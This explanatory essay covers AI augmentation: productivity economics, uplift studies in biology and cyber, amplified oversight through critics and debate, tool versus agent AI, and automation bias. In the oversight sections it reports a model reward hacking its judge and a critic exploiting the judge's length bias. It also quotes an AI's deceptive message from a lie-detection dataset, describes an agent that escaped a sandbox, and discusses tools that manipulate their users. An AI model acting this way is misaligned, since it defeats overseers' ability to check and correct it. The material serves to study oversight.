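A release is a version of the software that developers package for others to use. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that has to follow it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

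output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*L*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *X* is the amount of code and *L* is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more reviewing, testing and planning, or AI took over some of that work.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in most of the four online stores they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased in any store. Some of the additional programs may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable even if only three people use it.

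### Workers and owners

Workers who become more productive don't necessarily earn more. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this a poor measure of what the tools are worth, mainly because most of the value goes to employers.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that the direction of AI development affects how workers and owners divide the gains:

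1. Some machines let people do things that nobody could do before, which is augmentation. Others copy what people already do, which is automation.
2. Augmented workers are still necessary, so they can insist on a share of the gains. When a machine copies workers' abilities, employers can replace them, and more of the gains go to the machine's owners.
3. Nobody can buy or confiscate the knowledge in people's heads, so it spreads power widely. Once that knowledge is in a machine, a few owners can control it.
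4. Economic power brings political power. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth, but people whose work nobody needs would have little means of preventing the owners from ending the arrangement.

The trap is this last situation, in which people without power cannot regain it. The third step also happens when experts write rubrics for AI companies.

Brynjolfsson thinks three groups favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to reorganise the business, and wages are usually their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He believes this bias also wastes opportunities. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job, they would have had much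 more leisure but still only pottery, tunics and horse-drawn carts.

A positive augmentation effect does not protect a worker from replacement. In the earlier example, AI raises a worker's accuracy from 70% to 76%, but the AI alone would reach 80%, so the employer would gain 4 points of accuracy by replacing the worker. Synergy is negative in such a case, as it was on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

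A job contains more than one task. Brynjolfsson points out that radiologists have 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, including comforting patients. In a 2018 analysis of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none that consisted only of tasks machine learning could do, but AI has become far more capable since then.

Augmentation can eliminate jobs too. If AI doubles what each programmer produces and customers don't want more software, employers need half as many programmers. Brynjolfsson gives a more hopeful example. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He adds that the past doesn't guarantee the same outcome with AI. Use of new applications has stayed flat, which is an early sign that demand may not always keep up with productivity.

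Augmentation may also help some workers at the expense of others. If AI makes a new customer service agent nearly as good as an experienced one, the company has less reason to pay for experience. The experienced agent's knowledge becomes less scarce, and Brynjolfsson's second and third steps rely on that scarcity.

The fourth step is the most speculative. Pensioners in many countries have considerable political influence without working, because they vote. Brynjolfsson would probably point to his example of free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners largely failed to do so once they had more power. This shows that compensation isn't guaranteed, but not that it requires bargaining power at work.

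Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies both automate and augment, and that the outcome depends on how people use them. He therefore recommends taxing labour and capital more equally and supporting training, rather than having officials approve some inventions and ban others.

### Models that the public cannot use

A worker who relies on AI also depends on its supplier, and access already depends on what the worker or employer can pay. The company that He and colleagues studied placed no limit on its developers' AI use, and its spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The largest gains went with heavy use, which a freelancer or a small charity may not be able to afford at that level of spending.

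Some models are not available to customers at any price. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

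Experiments with public models may therefore underestimate what people inside these companies can do. The companies can also use their strongest models to speed up AI research, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

If a developer keeps a model internal, only a few thousand people benefit from it, and outsiders have fewer chances to find its faults. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But releasing the model also gives it to people with harmful aims. The developer could compromise by offering the model only to selected outsiders, such as hospitals or security teams, though the developer would then be deciding which outsiders gain an advantage. The danger added by a wider release depends on how much the model helps people cause harm.

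### Harmful uplift

Researchers measure this danger with uplift studies, which are augmentation experiments like those that measure how much AI helps people with useful work. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" in both kinds of research means an increase in human capability, and whether that increase is good depends on who benefits and for what purpose.

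In biology, AI has helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems relevant to biological misuse. Those with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores.

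The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under one condition. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

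The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. This negative synergy would be disappointing in a hospital, but in a safety evaluation it means the study may underestimate the danger, since novices could do better just by interfering less with the AI's answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such help carries over to practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks by themselves. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

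So few people finished that the trial could not detect a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

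Small gains on each step could greatly increase the chance of finishing a long project. If a project has three independent steps, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If AI raises every step to 56%, the chance of completing the project becomes 17.6%, almost three times as high. But if AI raises two steps to 56% and gives bad advice that lowers the third to 10%, the chance falls to about 3%, so a person can make more progress with AI and still be less likely to finish.

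Bad advice seems to have been part of the problem, along with the novices' lack of practical skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that today's models are harmless in novices' hands, although more accurate advice alone does not show how many more people would finish.

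In a post on the lessons of the trial, METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 one model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. That score could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Trials can test this, but they take months, and AI companies often release new models faster than that. Safety decisions about a new model therefore have to rely partly on tests of the AI alone and partly on trials with older models.

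Whether AI helps novices or experts more also matters for misuse, because there are far more novices. Suppose 1,000 experts each have a 50% chance of succeeding at some harmful project and a million novices each have a 0.01% chance. If all of them tried, about 500 experts and 100 novices would succeed. Raising the novices' chance to 0.1% would add 900 successes, while raising the experts' chance to 100% would add only 500. Most people would never try, but the example shows why safety researchers worry about the same levelling effect that is welcome in customer service. Experts with AI could still pose the greater danger if they are the only ones who can carry out the most destructive projects.

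There is less evidence about novices and cyberattacks. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one IT professional, new to hacking contests, who entered a national competition with the help of an AI agent system. The AI provided an overview and a strategy early on, but a single case without a control can't show how much it helped, let alone what a complete beginner could do. Studies of human uplift may also become less informative for cyberattacks than for biology. A cyberattack takes place on computers, so an agent may be able to carry out all of it, and the user's skill then matters much less than whether the agent accepts the request.

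## Can AI-assisted people supervise AI systems reliably?

AI tools can also improve the judgement of the people who train and check AI systems. This combines the two directions of augmentation, because those people then use their improved judgement to improve or correct another AI.

When answers are too long or technical for raters to judge, training on their preferences can teach a model to produce answers that only look right. Amplified oversight is the use of AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the newer term because "scalable" can also mean checking very many outputs.

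Researchers can test AI help with supervision only on tasks where they know the right answers, although it matters most where nobody does. They usually get around this with sandwiching, a method Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022. Researchers choose a task that experts can do but ordinary people can't, give ordinary people a model to work with, and measure how close they come to the experts' performance.

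### AI critics

In the simplest proposal, one model answers a question, a second model (the critic) points out possible flaws, and a person reads both and gives a verdict, which developers can then use for training. This assumes that people can confirm flaws they would not have found themselves. The assumption is plausible for computer programs, since an input that makes a program crash may be hard to find but is easy to try.

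OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code, made individual reviewers better. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than the AI alone. In the terms used earlier, there was an augmentation effect but no synergy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when a critic helps, using weaker AI models as judges instead of people. The judges decided whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, compared with letting the stronger model argue for its own answer unopposed. In the other two, it made no difference.

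The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. When it failed to help, the judges had summarised the criticism rather than checking it. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the two conditions from that of the models' general ability, but both would be easy to check before relying on a critic.

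### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers would train the AIs to win. The central assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy. This assumption could fail if a false argument is so complicated that the honest side can't show the judge where the mistake is.

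Early experiments found that debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, a setup that partly tests the ability to find evidence. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges without hiding a text from them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The statements concerned a scientific or technical subject that few people know well, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about it. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from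 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate corrected some false beliefs, and the improvement is statistically significant, but judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experiments had 507 participants, but the percentages imply that only about 90 were in this condition. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

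Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The performance of AI judges matters because a developer who wanted to use debate in training would need a great many verdicts, and AI judges are much cheaper than people.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate in training to address reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. A model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a copy of it criticised them, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the share that rejected it.

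Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having a program check the answers.

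This worked only with a word limit. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A 150-word limit prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Human judges have biases too, and this experiment can't show whether critics would learn to exploit them.

### Building up from easier tasks

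Two other proposals try to extend human judgement in stages. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling in 2018:

1. People train AI helpers on tasks that they can judge unaided.
2. The helpers assist people in judging a harder task. For a company's annual report, one might check the arithmetic and another the sources.
3. Developers train a new AI on these assisted judgements, and it becomes a helper for judging still harder tasks.

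The method assumes that judging work is easier than producing it, and that the existing helpers can do the parts of the judging that people can't.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in the same year, works with answers instead of judgements:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies.
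2. Developers train a new model to imitate the answers of this whole team.
3. Copies of the new model become the person's helpers, and the cycle repeats with harder questions.

If this works, each model answers alone about as well as the previous team did together. But it works only if hard questions can be split into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole, and if errors don't build up. If a question splits into 100 parts and the helpers have an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, they get all of them right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The person would have to notice and fix the errors in most of the other cases.

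Jain and colleagues write that nobody had yet evaluated either method on realistic tasks. There is some evidence about the splitting step. In 2021 researchers trained a model with human feedback to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then combining the summaries. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts on average, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model assembled the final answer. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions.

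Having a model divide the work into subtasks did not improve results on three sets of tasks about detecting deception. When given a conversation in which an AI advised someone on gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None of them involved checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, which was the purpose of the exercise.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on amplified oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. This depends a little on how amplified oversight is defined, since Jain and colleagues also count Constitutional AI, which replaces some human comparisons with AI ones.

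### Opportunity and risk

People can correct an AI only if they are sometimes right when it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether statements about a culture were true. The 416 raters, recruited online, made 35,613 judgements, three per item without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. In each condition, the most common of the three answers to an item counted as the human answer.

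Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items and the model, Claude Sonnet, on 65.3%. These averages don't show whether the two made the same mistakes, so Shi and colleagues define two further quantities:

- opportunity = P(people right, model wrong)
- risk = P(people wrong, model right)

Opportunity is the share of items on which switching from the model's answer to the human one would correct an error. Risk is the share on which switching would introduce one. Together with the two accuracies, they determine the rest:

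| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector, which always picked the correct answer if either the people or the model had it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Replacing the model with people would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, for a score 2.8 points below the model's.

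People and the model tended to make errors on the same items. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, compared with the 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347) expected if their errors had been independent. But a second model would have been a less useful partner than people were. Sonnet's errors resembled those of Google's Gemini more closely than those of people. On the test items, a perfect selector, which picks the correct answer whenever either partner gives it, would have scored 74.9% with the two models and at least 78.1% with people and either model. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with distorted photographs.

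The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected several otherwise suitable datasets because models already did them almost perfectly. They also allowed up to 10% of the reference answers to be wrong, so some apparent human corrections may be cases where the model was right and the answer key was wrong.

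### More right answers, fewer corrections

In one kind of assistance, raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence in them, to discourage raters from simply choosing the one it favoured. In the other kind, Gemini divided the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit Gemini's answers, and then completed the remaining subtasks and reviewed the final result.

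| | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With subtasks, people became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors. Gemini was right on about 634 of every 1,000 items and wrong on 366. Compared with unaided people, assisted people gave about 73 more right answers on the items Gemini got right and 53 fewer on those it got wrong, a net gain of 20 per 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The share of all items that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%.

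In the extreme case, a rater who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3%, better than unaided people managed, but would never correct a mistake. Gaining right answers while losing corrections is a small improvement if the human answer replaces the model's. But if people are there to catch the model's errors or to supply feedback for training it, the extra right answers add little and the lost corrections matter a great deal.

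One item from a test of lie detection shows how this can happen. An AI had told a user that eating disorders were statistically less likely in "my demographic", which presumed the user was male. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the second message as deceptive. Assisted raters saw a reason for calling it truthful, with the correct reading listed as an alternative, and two of the three called it truthful. In that dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

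The subtasks often left people little to do. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work. In the household robot tasks, unaided people correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% for people given subtasks and 81.2% for people given the three answers.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. Some groups were also small, with only 11 unaided raters for the robot tasks. For two of the datasets, the models had web search but the assistants did not, so raters sometimes received advice that was worse than the model's own answer. Poor advice probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions when raters saw Sonnet's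 suggestions. Still, both methods reduced corrections by similar amounts, and automation bias would have this effect.

### Finding the right cases

Much could still be gained if a system could identify when to prefer the human answer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, results averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the better single source.

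Some modest successes are not visible in the average. Choosing between unaided people and Sonnet based on which gave more consistent answers raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%. Perfect selection would have raised it to 79.1%, a gain of 12.1 points rather than 0.9.

The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to error. When a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. This consistency looked like certainty, so the rule kept the model's answer and discarded 39 human corrections.

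### Evidence instead of verdicts

Jain and colleagues had obtained better results on a narrower task, checking whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority of several raters 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences (14.6%) where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raises overall accuracy to 89.3%.

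They then compared nine kinds of help for these difficult sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or conclusions, improved accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate where it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, did not help, perhaps because raters had so much to read.

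The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Part of this last gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

Xu and colleagues applied the approach to a wider range of tasks and got much weaker results. The AI was much more accurate than the raters, who were right when it was wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

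| Study | People alone | AI alone | Best combination with unaided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, eight mixed datasets | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet on test items | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |

The 0.4-point gain in Xu and colleagues' study is about four of 952 questions, and the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. A system that refers low-confidence cases to people would therefore have missed the errors that matter most for safety.

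They also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Unlike in the later study by Shi and colleagues, people did not become worse at correcting the AI. They got so few of these questions right unaided that their accuracy may not have had much room to fall.

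The three studies suggest that the kind of help an AI gives matters more than the amount. Suggested answers mainly helped people agree with the AI when it was right. Only quotations that raters could check themselves clearly improved their work on doubtful cases without making them worse at catching errors. But that result comes from one task, and many safety judgements can't be checked against a web page.

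### As raters and models improve

The best kind of help also changes as people learn. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. An oversight system that works at first would therefore need regular retesting.

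Better models also make supervision harder because, if the people checking them are only as accurate as before, a larger share of their objections will be mistaken. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 ratings, the experts would raise 44 justified objections and 90 mistaken ones, so a third of their objections would be right. If a better AI is wrong on only 10, they would raise about 4 justified objections and 99 mistaken ones, and acting on all of them would make the ratings much worse.

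Elasky and colleagues cite a study that compared four oversight games. Debate did best when the gap in ability between overseer and AI was fixed, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger. Reference answers will also become harder to obtain once models match the experts who supply them. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence-based help on questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence, because a selector that uses confidence to choose answers for human review may never pick those.

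## Does keeping a person in charge of an AI tool keep people in control?

A supervisor who misses an AI's errors has little control over it, whatever their formal authority. To avoid this problem, some writers have argued for AI that has no goals of its own. They reason that an agent may work against its owner if their goals differ, whereas a tool only calculates and displays results, so its user should stay in control.

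### Tools without goals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. The driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as calculating which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with the alternatives and their likely consequences.

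The two kinds of system differ only in this last step, so turning a tool into an agent can be easy. For example, a route planner becomes part of a self-driving car when it is connected to the steering wheel. Karnofsky's argument therefore relies on people choosing not to turn tools into agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, extended the idea from one program to an economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited budget and a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without anyone building a single system with long-term goals. People would decide what to ask for and could compare the answers of competing services. Drexler didn't think this removed the danger from agents. *Unfortunately,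 I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns "is assumed, not debated".

### Cyborgism and Loom

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) applied the argument to language models, focusing on base models, which are trained only to predict text. These models made poor agents. They became incoherent over long documents, drifted from any goal, had little information about the current situation and gave very different results each time. Developers saw these traits as flaws and trained the models further to correct them. Kees and janus thought each correction brought dangerous autonomous agents closer.

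Kees and janus proposed leaving the model as it was and having a person supply the goals, the coherence and the contact with reality. Some of the model's flaws would then be useful. For example, someone who needs one good idea is better off with 50 different suggestions than with the same sensible one 50 times. The person would be in control "because the human is the only one steering", not just because they were the more powerful partner. Kees and janus hoped this would speed up safety research more than AI development in general.

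Their main example is Loom, an interface that janus built for GPT-3. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies an opening text.
2. The model writes several continuations. janus usually asked for a handful, but sometimes for as many as 100.
3. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and prunes the rest.
4. The model continues from there, and the user chooses again, usually within a paragraph. Loom saves the branches as a tree, so the user can return to any earlier point and take another path.

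The largest of janus's trees had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. janus wrote very little of the text but reported being able to steer it "anywhere I wished without having to write a word".

By Ashby's measure of selection, a Loom user who chooses one continuation out of eight supplies three bits. If each continuation is a 500-character paragraph and English carries roughly one bit per character, the paragraph contains about 500 bits, and the model supplies nearly all the rest. Over 100 paragraphs, the user's choices add up to 300 bits, enough to single out one path among 2³⁰⁰. Loom therefore gives its user a great deal of influence over where a text goes, but only among the options the model offers. If all eight continuations share a mistaken assumption, the user has to notice it and rewrite the text, because choosing between them can't remove it.

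There is little evidence that this way of working produces better research. janus's account describes one person's experience, and GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" to janus's work on alignment. The main benefit was a better understanding of how language models behave.

### Why tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more valuable and can become more intelligent. They are more valuable because they don't have to wait for a person to act on their output. They can become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations or experiments to run. Active learning is a modest example, since a classifier that chooses which examples people label can learn more from the same number of labels. So even someone who only wanted good answers would have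 a reason to build a system that acts.

Kees and janus raised a similar objection to their own proposal. They could think of few ways to make a system more useful without also making it more like an agent. They gave the example of a missile, whose designer can improve its shape and aim but can't predict every gust of wind. An onboard computer that corrects its course makes the missile much more accurate, and also a little more like an agent. They also expected that people would be tempted to record the choices users made in Loom and train a model to make those choices instead.

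The tool could even recommend building an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better at the task than anything else the user has, so the best plan could be to let the AI do the task. The user can refuse, but a competitor given the same advice might accept.

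The user's own speed is a further disadvantage. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the most that one can gain by speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the work the machine can take over, and *s* is how many times faster the machine does it. Suppose a piece of research takes a person ten hours, and an AI can take over eight hours of the work. The person spends the other two reading the results and choosing where to go next.

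| Speed of the AI compared with a person | Speed-up if the person keeps two hours of the work | Speed-up if the AI does everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 100 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

Removing the person makes the work about 2.8 times as fast with the slower AI and about 21 times as fast with the faster one. The pressure to leave people out therefore grows as AI improves, provided the AI does the person's share about as well. One commenter on *Cyborgism* would have been very surprised if the method sped up research by even 50%. If a person has to keep two-thirds of the work, the speedup can't exceed 50%.

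Another commenter replied that the same bottleneck limits the damage. A partnership that has to wait for a person can't improve itself suddenly, and the person has time to notice when something goes wrong. An organisation gets this advantage only if it accepts the delay. The software company that He and colleagues studied still had human review, but as AI increased output, a growing share of the code went without it.

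Since 2023, developers have done most of what Kees and janus hoped they would avoid. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to AI companies building the agents their users want. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that same month after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

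The premise that useful language models are poor agents is therefore out of date. Researchers can still use a base model with Loom, but they give up the training that lets current models complete long tasks. The weaker claim that AI can help people think without acting for them has held up better. The sounding board that improved non-experts' advertisements is one example. But most people "in charge" of a current agent set its goal, see some of its work and can stop it, without choosing every paragraph.

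### Steering the person who steers

Even a person who chooses every paragraph may be less in control than they think. Several commenters on *Cyborgism* doubted that the human alone was in control. One objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the combined system of human and model. Another pointed out that the model also determines where the text goes between the person's choices, and that the characters it writes sometimes pursue goals.

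A third commenter had worked much as janus had and described losing the sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, which made them vulnerable to hurtful things the characters said. janus recognised the experience and had deliberately designed interfaces to encourage it, but found that seeing several continuations at once helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. A chatbot that gives a single answer lacks this protection. However, comparing continuations does not expose a slant they all share, which the user may mistake for a fact about the subject.

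A writing assistant can change its users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Participants could reject every suggestion, so in the tool argument's terms they were fully in charge.

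Such influence can arise without anyone intending it, including the model. Branwen's essay mentions that a system built only to answer questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones. If developers reward a model for accuracy, and some of its answers happen to lead to simpler follow-up questions, training could reinforce those answers.

The best reply to the concern that AI tools influence their users is that books, teachers and newspapers have always influenced how people think. People can reduce this influence by consulting several sources. With AI tools, they can use models from different developers, though models trained on similar text may share a slant. It also helps to write down an opinion before seeing the AI's, so that people can tell whether their own has changed.

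### Approval without a decision

People can also keep formal control while hardly deciding anything. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. Those who also had an automated aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to alert them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

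Professionals make such errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

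Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, radiologists gave the AI too little weight. A rule that only requires a person to be in charge of the AI doesn't determine whether that person will trust it too much or too little.

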